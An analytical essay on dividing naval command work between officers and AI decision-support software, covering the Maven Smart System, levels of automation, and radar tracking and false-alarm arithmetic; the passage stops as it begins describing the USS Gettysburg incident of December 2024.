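# Human-machine teaming in naval command: dividing sensing, forecasting and framing between officers and AI decision support

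## How naval command works and what AI already does in it

Human-machine teaming in naval command is the sharing of a commander's work between officers and software. Warships and fleet headquarters gather more data than their staffs can read, and computers have helped to sort it for decades. Newer software can also label objects in video, compare plans and answer questions in ordinary language, so navies have to decide which parts of the work to hand over. Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza heads US Naval Information Forces, which trains and equips the Navy's information specialists. In February 2026 he said he wants AI to handle the data analysis so that leaders can apply their "experience, judgment, and intuition" to the hard decisions (MeriTalk, 2026). Whether that split is sensible depends on what officers do in two quite different rooms.

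### The ship: minutes

A warship's watch team tracks everything around the ship and directs its weapons from the combat information centre, a closed, dark room. It is called the operations room on British ships and the combat direction center on American carriers. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated and fairly old lesson for junior officers, divides the room's work into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. The plotting tables in that lesson are outdated, but the jobs remain. Under the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), enlisted sailors still operate the room's surveillance radars, identification equipment and displays.

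The captain commands the ship, and the tactical action officer represents the captain in the use of weapons and the ship's defence. The tactical action officer usually holds authority to release weapons, so the ship can fire before the captain reaches the combat information centre. This officer runs the centre in wartime, while a more junior watch officer runs it during peacetime steaming. Tracking and identification operators, an electronic warfare supervisor and a weapons coordinator work under them. Okerman reported in *This is the TAO* (2019) that officers on the carrier *John C. Stennis* typically needed six to twelve months to rise from watch officer to tactical action officer.

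When a radar operator picks up an aircraft, the tracking team enters it in the ship's combat system as a track, the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, movement and assigned identity. At first the identity is "unknown". An operator queries the aircraft with IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that draws an automatic coded reply from friendly aircraft. An aircraft that doesn't reply is not necessarily hostile. Another U.S. Navy *Division Officer Training* lesson, on air warfare, treats "potentially hostile" as meaning no more than unknown. Meanwhile, the electronic warfare team listens for the aircraft's own radar and compares the signal with a list of known emitters, friendly and hostile. If the signal matches a threat, the supervisor tells the tactical action officer at once. Other ships send their own tracks over a data link.

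The tactical action officer must now interpret this information. Commander Kristopher Meyer, who ran the room on the *Stennis*, told Okerman that the job was to identify the unknown contacts, determine which could be threats and be ready to respond. The choices range from watching a little longer, to sending a radio warning or changing course, to giving an order to fire, which the weapons coordinator relays to the missile or gun team. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a unit may use force, limit those choices.

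Throughout, officers try to maintain what they call situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Because this understanding is the officer's own, even a perfectly accurate track on the screen does not help an officer who has misread it or has not had time to look at it.

### The fleet headquarters: hours and days

A maritime operations centre is the headquarters from which a fleet staff plans and directs many ships. The US Navy has ten. According to the US Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025), the centre draws its people from the staff's permanent departments, such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Some keep a continuous watch, while others meet in mixed teams, including one on targeting and one on rules of engagement. The headquarters therefore helps to shape the rules that a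 tactical action officer will later have to apply quickly. According to the US Navy's *Maritime Operations at the Operational Level of War* (2008), the staff lawyer goes to the intelligence and operations sections for information when refining those rules.

The staff works on three time horizons at once. Current operations handles "what is" by following the orders now in force, maintaining the shared picture and alerting the commander when something important changes. Future operations handles "what if" by preparing for contingencies. Future plans handles "what's next", the following phase of a campaign. The staff coordinates this work through a daily cycle of briefings, meetings and reports, which the Navy calls the battle rhythm.

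The U.S. Naval War College guide divides planning into six steps. The staff analyses the mission, develops courses of action (candidate plans detailed enough to compare), wargames them, and compares them for the commander's decision. It then writes the order and hands the plan over for execution. This takes time. For comparison, the U.S. joint cycle for planning a day's air sorties has followed a 72-hour timeline for decades, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

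The tactical action officer decides how to respond to a single aircraft, while the fleet commander decides where a dozen ships should be later in the week. The fleet staff can request another reconnaissance flight, argue over a plan, and discard it. But its mistakes have wider effects, and a captain at sea may be dealing with one before anyone at headquarters notices it.

### Sensing, forecasting and framing

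People in both rooms do three kinds of thinking. The first, sensing, means detecting objects, locating them and working out what kind they are. One example is deciding whether a faint underwater sound comes from a submarine. The US Navy tried AI-powered sonar for that job during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, 2026). Much of sensing is now data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one set of tracks.

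Forecasting means estimating what will happen next, including what would follow from each available plan. The humblest naval example is the closest point of approach, which radar operators have long worked out for every surface contact to avoid collisions. Let r be the contact's position relative to the ship and v its velocity relative to the ship. The two are closest at time

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

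and the distance between them is then |r + vt|. Take a contact 10 nautical miles due east which, relative to the ship, moves west at 16 knots and south at 12. The formula gives a closest approach of 6 miles in 24 minutes. A computer does this instantly and without error, for hundreds of contacts at a time, but the answer holds only if neither vessel turns.

Framing means deciding what kind of situation this is, and so which facts matter and what an adversary's move means. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), three US Navy officers, describe a carrier group that has lost its satellite link and may have only minutes to respond. The watch officers ask whether the cause is equipment failure, accidental interference or jamming. A failed part needs repair, but jamming may mean an attack is on its way, and the admiral must then consider switching on radars that the ships had kept off to stay hidden.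 The question is partly about intent, which is what an adversary is trying to achieve, as distinct from what it can do or is doing now.

At headquarters, framing is formally called operational design, and one of its steps is to "define the problem." A fleet staff often skips operational design. U.S. Naval War College faculty explain that higher commands normally do this work, and that a fleet commander usually receives a complicated but well-structured problem and can begin planning at once. The frame used in a ship's operations room may therefore have come from two or three levels up.

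The tasks overlap. A track's identity field sits next to its position and speed, but entering "hostile" there requires some view of what the other side is trying to do.

### What the Maven Smart System does

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. CSET defines AI decision-support systems more broadly, to include software that also acts on information. The difference matters once a system can pass on an order as well as suggest one.

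The most widely used American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven puts many data feeds on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone video, and people check the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target and compares the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank these assets. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

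Most of that is sensing, with some narrow forecasting at the end. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models inside Maven can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Interpreting intent is framing, which Vernazza would leave to leaders. CSIS gives no measure of how well the models do these tasks. Anthropic's Claude had supplied these functions until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its removal, and CSIS could not establish which model would replace it.

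The best-known performance figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because the result covers only army targeting, it doesn't show how much a fleet commander's other decisions would benefit.

Evidence of naval use of Maven comes mainly from an August 2025 interview with Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, then director of naval intelligence, which Station HYPO (2025), a naval blog, reposted from a contractors' networking group. Thomas said that fleets and operations centres used Maven as a single display for correlating sources. Staffs also fed it data on the condition of ships' equipment and weapons, and replaced slide briefings with status boards that update in near-real time. He said that reports that had taken hours now took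 minutes. Many of these savings came from routine work on tracking the state of the Navy's own ships. Thomas also said that the Navy was still assessing Maven for adoption, even though sailors were already using it.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained the memo, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) is based on a separate viewing of it. The transition was due by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). By then US forces had used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available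 service-wide* (2026); about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer.

Totals for the whole military are less certain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users by starting from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But Thomas put the number at "more than 17,000" in August 2025.

Less is publicly known about AI in naval command outside the United States. CSIS counts NATO allies among Maven's users but does not break them down by country or navy. Britain has tested software advisers alongside naval personnel in its Intelligent Ship trials, which are research, not a fielded system. Posey writes in *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* that China is investing heavily in AI, which he considers important for command and control. But he is a US Navy commander giving a personal view and names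 no Chinese system, so his remark is weak evidence of what Chinese ships or headquarters have in service.

### What the US Navy plans for its operations centres

American admirals describe AI in the operations centres sometimes as a possibility and sometimes as a plan. In the February speech, Vernazza said that AI tools "could" anticipate an adversary's courses of action, suggest the best American options and match weapons to targets. He was more tentative with reporters at the same conference, saying there was "probably some AI to be done" in current and future planning, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual*. On April 20 he told another audience that the Navy "will create" a human-machine team able to anticipate and recommend, as Taylor reported in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (2026).

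At the same exposition on the same day, Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, director of warfighting integration on the Navy staff, said that AI was already active in the centres in three areas. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026) lists these as making sense of large amounts of data, generating courses of action by modelling responses to adversary moves, and exchanging data between machines for rapid automated sequences. The two admirals can both be right if "active" includes trials at a few headquarters, but neither report identifies a system or a centre where software now generates courses of action. ExecutiveBiz (2026) lists the same three areas but credits them to GovCIO, so the claim still rests on a single public statement.

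A purchasing document shows more exactly what the Navy wants. In May 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for a program called SAILS (Situational Awareness by Intelligent Learning Systems). According to the notice, quoted at length in DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers* (2025), the software should attach a confidence score to each track and alert the watch when a score crosses a threshold. It should also recommend how to allocate sensors, ships, aircraft and satellites, taking into account bandwidth, geography, the reliability of each sensor and the model's own past performance. Users should be able to change its goals and constraints in ordinary language and inspect its reasoning as far as possible. The requirements cover sensing and forecasting in some detail but do not include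 interpreting the adversary's intent. Because the notice is a request for bids, it is not evidence that any maritime operations centre has the software.

BryerJoyner also told GovCIO Media & Research, for *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, that staff must understand how the software arrives at a recommendation and that commanders will stay part of the decision. She named reducing hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce, as a top priority.

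In February 2026, John Phelan, then Navy Secretary, said the Navy was deploying a kit at sea that collects a ship's operational data so that engineers can retrain AI models on it (FedTech, *WEST 2026*, 2026). Hung Cao, his acting successor, signed a broader plan in July. The official summary, the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), mostly covers data standards, computing, staff and faster approval. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), the Navy is to have an "AI War Council" by the end of December 2026 and double its qualified data and AI engineers by the fourth quarter of fiscal 2029. The council's duties include approving in advance how the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment will change in wartime.

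## Ways to divide a decision between people and machines

Vernazza proposes that software analyse the data and leaders make the hard decisions. Similar schemes go back to one for air traffic control in 1951. Psychologists and engineers wrote the early ones, and an economist and a political scientist later wrote one about war. None of the schemes has a clear place for framing.

### Comparing abilities

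Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for the board planning America's future air navigation equipment. They judged people better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

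De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, explain that a literal reading of the list would have designers automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. The 1951 text was more careful and included a warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. The warning was justified. One of the text's examples of human superiority was how easily people recognise their own car when it is dusty or parked at an odd angle, which software can now do too. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of its items. Even people's advantage in detecting faint sounds is in dispute now that the US Navy has tried AI sonar.

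Framing falls mainly under judgment on this list, and Fitts and colleagues explained judgment largely as a kind of memory. In their account, an experienced controller who meets a new kind of emergency recalls similar ones and acts on the resemblance. This fairly describes how a watch officer might recognise jamming, but it leaves out how much risk the officer is willing to take. Comparing the abilities of people and machines also requires knowing what the task is. The officers who had lost their satellite link first had to decide whether their task was to repair a fault or to prepare for an attack.

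### Ten levels, then four stages

A list of abilities doesn't settle who acts when a person and a machine share one job. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with that problem for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and their answer was a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the wording that most people now use. In paraphrase it runs:

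| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
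| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

The biggest step for a warship is from level 5 to level 6, because level 6 is the first level at which a missile launches if the officer does nothing.

The scale describes what the machine may do, which can differ from what people do with it. If standing orders oblige an officer to accept every suggestion, a level 4 system has more control than its level indicates. The scale also applies only after somebody has framed the situation. Even at level 2 there is already a set of options, and a set is complete only for a particular kind of situation. Options for shooting down an attacker, for example, don't include helping a lost airliner find its way.

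A single number also can't describe a ship whose radar tracks aircraft automatically but whose crew fires every weapon by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. In the SAILS notice, for instance, the Navy wanted the first two stages heavily automated but only recommendations at the third.

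Framing spans these stages. It draws on analysis, limits the decisions that anyone will consider, and affects what information is acquired. An officer who suspects jamming, for example, looks for different evidence from one who suspects a broken antenna. In a reply to comments by fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Designers can still use the stages as a checklist, but it is doubtful that they describe how an officer thinks.

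### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from available data, which includes labelling a ship in a photograph as well as forecasting the future. Judgment means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. They argue from economics that when a good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. On this view, AI makes prediction cheaper and so increases the need for judgment.

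A little algebra shows the difference. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that an approaching aircraft is about to attack. Let W be the harm of shooting down an innocent aircraft and H the harm of failing to stop an attacker. If the ship must choose now, firing has the lower expected harm when

pH > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + H)

Suppose p is 0.7. In a tense week of peace, the captain might regard the wrongful shooting as three times as bad as the missed attack. The threshold is then 0.75, and the ship holds fire. In wartime the same captain might weigh the two equally, which lowers the threshold to 0.5, and the ship fires. The prediction hasn't changed. (The formula leaves out the choice of waiting for better information, which is often the best one while there is still time.)

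A commander can sometimes set the payoffs in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that if people can define precisely when to take an action, a machine can apply that one judgment to a great many cases. They treat rules of engagement as part of this judgment, which sets goals and limits. When situations vary too much, each prediction needs a fresh judgment, and junior officers take on some of that work.

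Machines are likely to do best where data are plentiful and goals well defined, as in logistics. People have the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and the judgment is difficult. Intelligence and planning combine plentiful data with difficult judgment, so they suit people and machines working together. Automation is risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and could lead to a targeting error, for example.

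Framing is hard to place in this scheme because someone has to choose the question before a case can be sorted. For example, if the question about an unidentified aircraft is whether to shoot a hostile aircraft, the goal is clear but the data are thin, so the case belongs with targeting errors. The same case belongs with strategy and command if the question is what another government is trying to show by sending the aircraft.

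Framing also divides into prediction and judgment. Estimating the pilot's intent is prediction, because the intent is a hidden fact, while deciding how much a mistake would matter is judgment. But p above is the probability of one named possibility, and an officer may need to think of another, such as that the pilot has come to provoke the ship into switching on its radars. Goldfarb and Lindsay leave people to determine which predictions to make, though they don't treat this as a separate step.

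They match their four parts to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American military theorist John Boyd devised, and they put prediction at "orient". Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reads Boyd very differently, taking orientation to be the view of the world that people form from culture, experience and unfolding events, which shapes what they observe. That is close to framing, and Johnson treats it as the main reason for keeping people, whereas the four-part scheme gives the "orient" step mostly to machines.

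### One aircraft, four allocations

Suppose an aircraft 42 nautical miles away is flying straight at a ship at 420 knots, or 7 miles a minute. It hasn't answered the IFF query or a radio warning. Its radar isn't transmitting, and it is a few miles outside the nearest airline route. If the ship can fire only before the aircraft comes within 14 miles, the watch team has four minutes to decide whether to fire.

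At level 1 in all four stages, everything is manual. Operators plot the aircraft's positions, work out its course and speed, check the airline routes and report by voice. If that takes two and a half minutes, the tactical action officer has ninety seconds left to think about what the pilot is doing. The officer can at least ask the person who plotted the track how good it is.

In the second arrangement, software senses and forecasts while people frame and decide. Within seconds the screen shows one fused track, the aircraft's projected path and the time left before it reaches 14 miles. The officer has most of the four minutes to consider whether this is a lost airliner, a patrol aircraft testing the ship's reactions or an attack. The officer also has time to try another radio frequency, or to turn the ship and see whether the aircraft follows. Vernazza's proposal looks most like this arrangement.

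The third arrangement adds a recommendation. The software gives a 0.7 probability of attack, proposes a missile and will launch it if the officer approves, which is level 5. Somebody must already have chosen the probability at which the software recommends firing, perhaps months earlier and ashore. The officer can still consider what the pilot wants, but the screen steers the officer toward the narrower question of whether to agree.

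In the last arrangement, level 6, the ship fires automatically unless someone vetoes it. As the aircraft nears 14 miles, the software starts a countdown of, say, twenty seconds. If the officer is still undecided when it ends, the missile launches, whereas under the other three arrangements it would not. The people who wrote the firing conditions did most of the framing, and the officer has twenty seconds to notice if they failed to foresee this case.

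The radar data could be identical throughout, and the same software could be running in the last three cases.

### The case for leaving framing to people

The argument for the second arrangement, with machines sensing and forecasting while people frame, needs four premises:

1. Where relevant data exist, machines sense and predict better than people, or faster.
2. What a move means, and how much risk is acceptable, depend on values and context that the data lack.
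3. People can keep the tasks apart, so that the machine's output doesn't settle the person's judgment.
4. People keep the time, knowledge and independence to judge.

There is little reason to bring in the machine without the first, or to reserve framing for people without the second. The other two concern whether the division survives in practice. If either fails, the officer may still formally make the decision while the software's output in effect determines the choice.

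**Machines and relevant data.** The premise that machines have the relevant data is easy to accept for calculating the closest point of approach but harder for assessing an enemy. An adversary can hide, send false signals or corrupt the data used to train a model. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) stress that machine prediction needs good data and clear judgment, and that both may be lacking in war. In their earlier essay, they argue that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem.

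The reply is that the premise covers only cases with relevant data, and that bad data mislead people too. A navy can let a machine calculate an aircraft's path without letting it guess the aircraft's next turn. This is a good reply, but it requires somebody to notice when past data have stopped being relevant, and Goldfarb and Lindsay give that job to people. How far the officer should rely on the machine's prediction therefore depends partly on the officer's frame.

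**Values and missing context.** Johnson lists questions he thinks narrow AI handles badly, such as when a state should de-escalate a crisis. He argues that machines lack the intuition people draw from experience, and that there is hardly any data on some dangerous situations, especially nuclear war. Goldfarb and Lindsay say machines don't understand why their predictions matter.

But these arguments predate current language models, and the most serious challenge to them is that such models may judge intent well. A staff can now give a model its orders, a summary of the week's diplomacy and an account of the last encounter, and ask what the pilot is probably trying to do. If judgment is largely the recall of similar cases, as Fitts and colleagues thought, a model trained on more naval history than any officer could read could plausibly have good judgment. According to Batir, Maven's models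 can already help with this. Neither Johnson's paper nor Goldfarb and Lindsay's can show that a 2026 model reads intent worse than a naval officer. That would require testing both on the same cases, and the right answer is often unavailable because a navy seldom learns what the other pilot was thinking.

Half of the premise holds despite this objection, even if the models prove excellent. A machine may estimate intent better than a person does, because intent is a fact about somebody else, but a navy and its government choose how much risk is acceptable. Data about the aircraft cannot determine the right ratio of W to H, although a model could help a commander to see what a given ratio would lead to. The claim about missing context is weaker. It was stronger when the available software mostly labelled pictures, and each new source that a staff connects to a model weakens it further.

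One way to divide a decision is to have the machine only predict and the officer only judge. Johnson doubts that this division will last, for several reasons. Tired or hurried people rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias), and they may treat the machine as if it were a person. Organisations politicise intelligence, and rival states press each other to act first. Johnson also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system which selects what people see, without disclosing what it left out, has power over what they think about.

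In the case of the unidentified aircraft, even a brief label such as "possible hostile, 0.7" reports a prediction and also suggests what the encounter is about. Language models further blur the line between prediction and framing, because they can deliver a prediction inside a paragraph that already explains what the adversary is trying to do. Johnson wrote before such systems were common, but they support his argument here.

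Designers can resist some of this by showing the track and the supporting evidence without a hostile label, displaying more than one explanation, or having officers record their own view before they see the software's. Experiments can test whether such measures work. Johnson mentions training and wargames as ways to maintain a boundary, though he expects the pressures to wear it down. He gives causes for the blurring but doesn't measure it, so his paper is a better reason to test the premise on real crews than to abandon it.

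In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the method of dividing work by listing what people and machines each do better. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for Fitts's list. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms human work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer can't automate one part of a job and expect the rest to stay the same. Critics call that expectation the substitution myth. In a later passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, Dekker says that using a computer's strength creates new, often unexpected, human strengths and weaknesses.

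A watch officer who has spent years around plotting teams may know which radar struggles in rain, and may have noticed that the aircraft slowed a minute ago. When software does the plotting, the officer gains time but may lose some of the knowledge needed to use it well. The extra time could as easily go into checking the software, or into a second aircraft that the ship takes on because it now has the capacity, as into the thinking assumed in the second arrangement above.

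De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate a function when the machine performs it better. They think critics are wrong to fault it for leaving out everything else. They may be right, but a theory that predicts what navies will automate can't show that the remaining work makes a job anyone can do well. Framing might stay with officers only because no one has found a way to automate it.

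The four-stage scheme offers a better answer to Dekker and Woods. Parasuraman and colleagues accept that automation changes what people do, and they judge a design mainly by its effects on people. A navy can follow this approach and still divide the work, provided it treats the division as provisional and checks how it affects officers' workload, awareness and skill. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and automation can get along. A navy also needs to answer that question, but it still has to decide who does what, because a warship's orders must specify who may release a weapon.

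Fitts and colleagues had seen part of the danger. They thought people were poor monitors of automatic equipment and that monitoring was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They wanted people to have active jobs and, as a rule, wanted machines to monitor people. On the ship, their advice would mean letting the officer build the case for firing while software checked it and raised an alarm if, say, the target matched an airliner's flight plan. This doesn't guarantee good judgment, but it keeps the officer working on the problem before the last twenty seconds.

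### Judging better and being accountable

Vernazza's remark about experience, judgment and intuition suggests that leaders judge some things better than software does. BryerJoyner's assurance that commanders will stay part of the decision could be true even if software judged everything at least as well as they do. People who argue for human control often move from one claim to the other without distinguishing them.

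Whether people judge better than machines is an empirical question, and the answer could vary by task and change with a new model. People might be better at reading a pilot's intent but not at choosing which missile to use. Accountability concerns who must explain a use of force and bear the consequences. Even if software came to read intent better than any officer in the fleet, a person would still have to answer for a missile that hit an airliner.

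Accountability alone doesn't require that person to do the framing. A captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground may have to answer for it, even though someone else had the watch. An admiral could likewise answer for having chosen to rely on a machine's reading of an adversary. But accountability does require a person with the authority to set the machine's limits and enough understanding of the machine to set them sensibly.

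The division of a decision also has to be fair to the person held responsible for it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result. An officer with twenty seconds to veto a launch is in that position. Other people chose the threshold and wrote the firing conditions, and the officer may have had no chance to question either. If the missile hits an airliner, an inquiry that examines only the officer's failure to veto the launch will miss most of the people who made the decision.

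## Sensing: establishing what is out there

An officer deciding what to do about an unidentified aircraft works from a track on a screen. By the time the track appears, the ship's software has treated a series of echoes as one object and worked out its speed and direction. It may also have labelled the object friendly. Any of this can be wrong, and some errors are much harder to notice than others.

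### From echo to track

Data fusion starts with detection. Radar receivers pick up constant noise from waves, rain, birds and their own electronics, so engineers set a threshold and the software treats any stronger signal as a possible object. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but hides more small or distant objects. Operators can often recognise false detections because they flicker and don't follow a steady path. A missed object is worse because an empty patch of screen looks the same whether the sky there is empty or the radar can't detect what is in it.

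A few seconds later the radar delivers a new batch of reports, and the software has to match each one to a track. It predicts where every tracked object should be by now and looks for a report near that point. How near depends on the size of the usual errors, so the software works with a ratio:

d = |z − x| / σ

Here z is the reported position, x is the predicted position, and σ is the typical gap between them when both belong to the same object. A common rule is to reject any report with d above about 3. If σ is 0.1 nautical miles, a report 0.2 nautical miles from the predicted position fits the track (d = 2), but one 0.6 nautical miles away (d = 6) doesn't, and the software may start a new track for it.

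When two aircraft fly close together, each one's report can fit the other's track, and the software may swap the two. If one was labelled a friend, the label passes to the other aircraft. The operator still sees two tracks and has little reason to suspect an error. When sensors are aligned to slightly different norths, one aircraft appears as two. An operator may notice the duplicate because the two tracks move together, though this is hard in a crowded sky.

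The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that American air defences, including Aegis, the combat system on Navy cruisers and destroyers, were a long way from reliably matching tracks from different sensors. Engineers have upgraded Aegis many times since, so the finding is a warning about this type of fault and not a description of today's ships.

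The third step is estimating motion. The software blends its prediction with the new report, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P and R are the squares of the typical errors in the prediction and the report. Suppose the software predicts that an aircraft is 20 miles away, give or take 0.3, and the radar reports 20.6, give or take 0.1. Then K is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9, and the new estimate is 20.54 miles. This is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, which engineers have used for tracking since the 1960s.

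The tracking filter relies on an assumption about how sharply objects turn. When an aircraft turns more sharply than that, the displayed course lags behind the real one for a few seconds. If sensor reports stop, the software usually keeps moving the track along its predicted path for a while, which engineers call coasting. This is useful when an aircraft disappears briefly behind clutter, but unless the display marks a coasting track, it looks as reliable as one based on recent reports.

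The last step is to identify the aircraft. The software, or an operator, combines the IFF reply with the aircraft's radar emissions, the airline routes and any reports from other ships. American forces also use Link 16, a radio data network. Aircraft on it automatically send the fleet what Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes as a "Precise Participant Location and Identification" message, or PPLI. Matching any of this evidence to the wrong track can lead to a mistaken identification. Operators are badly placed to catch the mistake, because a label such as "unknown" doesn't show whether the equipment sent a query and got no reply, lost the reply, or failed to send the query.

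### The silent transponder

An aircraft may fail to answer an IFF query for several reasons. Its transponder may be broken, or its crew may have loaded the wrong code or switched the transponder off to stay hidden. It may be an enemy aircraft with no valid code to send. The fault may also be in the ship's own equipment. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, either the jet's transponder or the battery's ability to receive its signal had failed, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

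The silence is therefore weak evidence about whose aircraft it is, and even weaker evidence about what the pilot wants. Even if a camera shows that the aircraft is a rival navy's patrol plane, the officer still has to work out whether its crew intends to observe, provoke or guide an attack.

Sometimes, though, a contact's intent is hardly in doubt once the watch team has identified it. This is true of both the fleet's own tanker aircraft coming back to land and a cruise missile heading for the ship, so telling them apart is almost entirely a sensing problem.

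### Why most alarms can be false

The software in the earlier example gave a 0.7 probability of attack. A number like that should depend on how common attackers are as well as on what the sensors show, and Bayes' rule combines the two. Let M mean that the contact is a missile, F that it is a friendly aircraft and A that the classifier raises an alarm. Then

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | F) P(F)]

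The Defense Science Board's figures for Iraq show how much the commonness of each matters. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Imagine a classifier that flags 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 0.1% of aircraft. Both error rates are illustrative and are not measurements of Patriot. The classifier would flag 8.91 missiles on average (9 × 0.99) and 41 friendly aircraft (41,000 × 0.001). The chance that any one alarm is right is therefore

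8.91 / (8.91 + 41) ≈ 0.18

About four alarms in five would be for friendly aircraft. Catching every missile would hardly change this, because the 41 false alarms would remain. For nine alarms in ten to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one aircraft in 41,000.

The calculation treats each sortie as a single chance to make a mistake, but some sorties never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The board thought the batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. The count of nine missiles also appears to be incomplete. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, cites a US Central Command spokesperson who said the batteries had let six more go because of where they were likely to land. Counting all 15 raises the figure from 18% to 27%, so most alarms would still be false.

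However, a monthly average is a poor guide to a particular minute. During an attack, a watch team might reasonably estimate that one in ten unidentified contacts approaching the ship is a missile. Missiles never answer IFF. If working equipment fails to get an answer from 2% of friendly aircraft, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. By Bayes' rule, silence then raises the probability that a contact is a missile from 10% to 85%.

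Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ship's IFF is so faulty that 80% of friendly aircraft seem silent. The same silence then raises the probability of a missile only from 10% to 12%. The screen would look identical in both cases, so a team that didn't know about the fault would be fairly sure it was facing a missile when the odds were roughly seven to one against.

### USS Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

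The cruiser *Gettysburg* made a mistake of this kind in the Red Sea. It commanded air defence for the strike group around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The carrier had deployed in September 2024 and entered the Red Sea that December to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. The two ships had practised together little. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). *Gettysburg* spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group.

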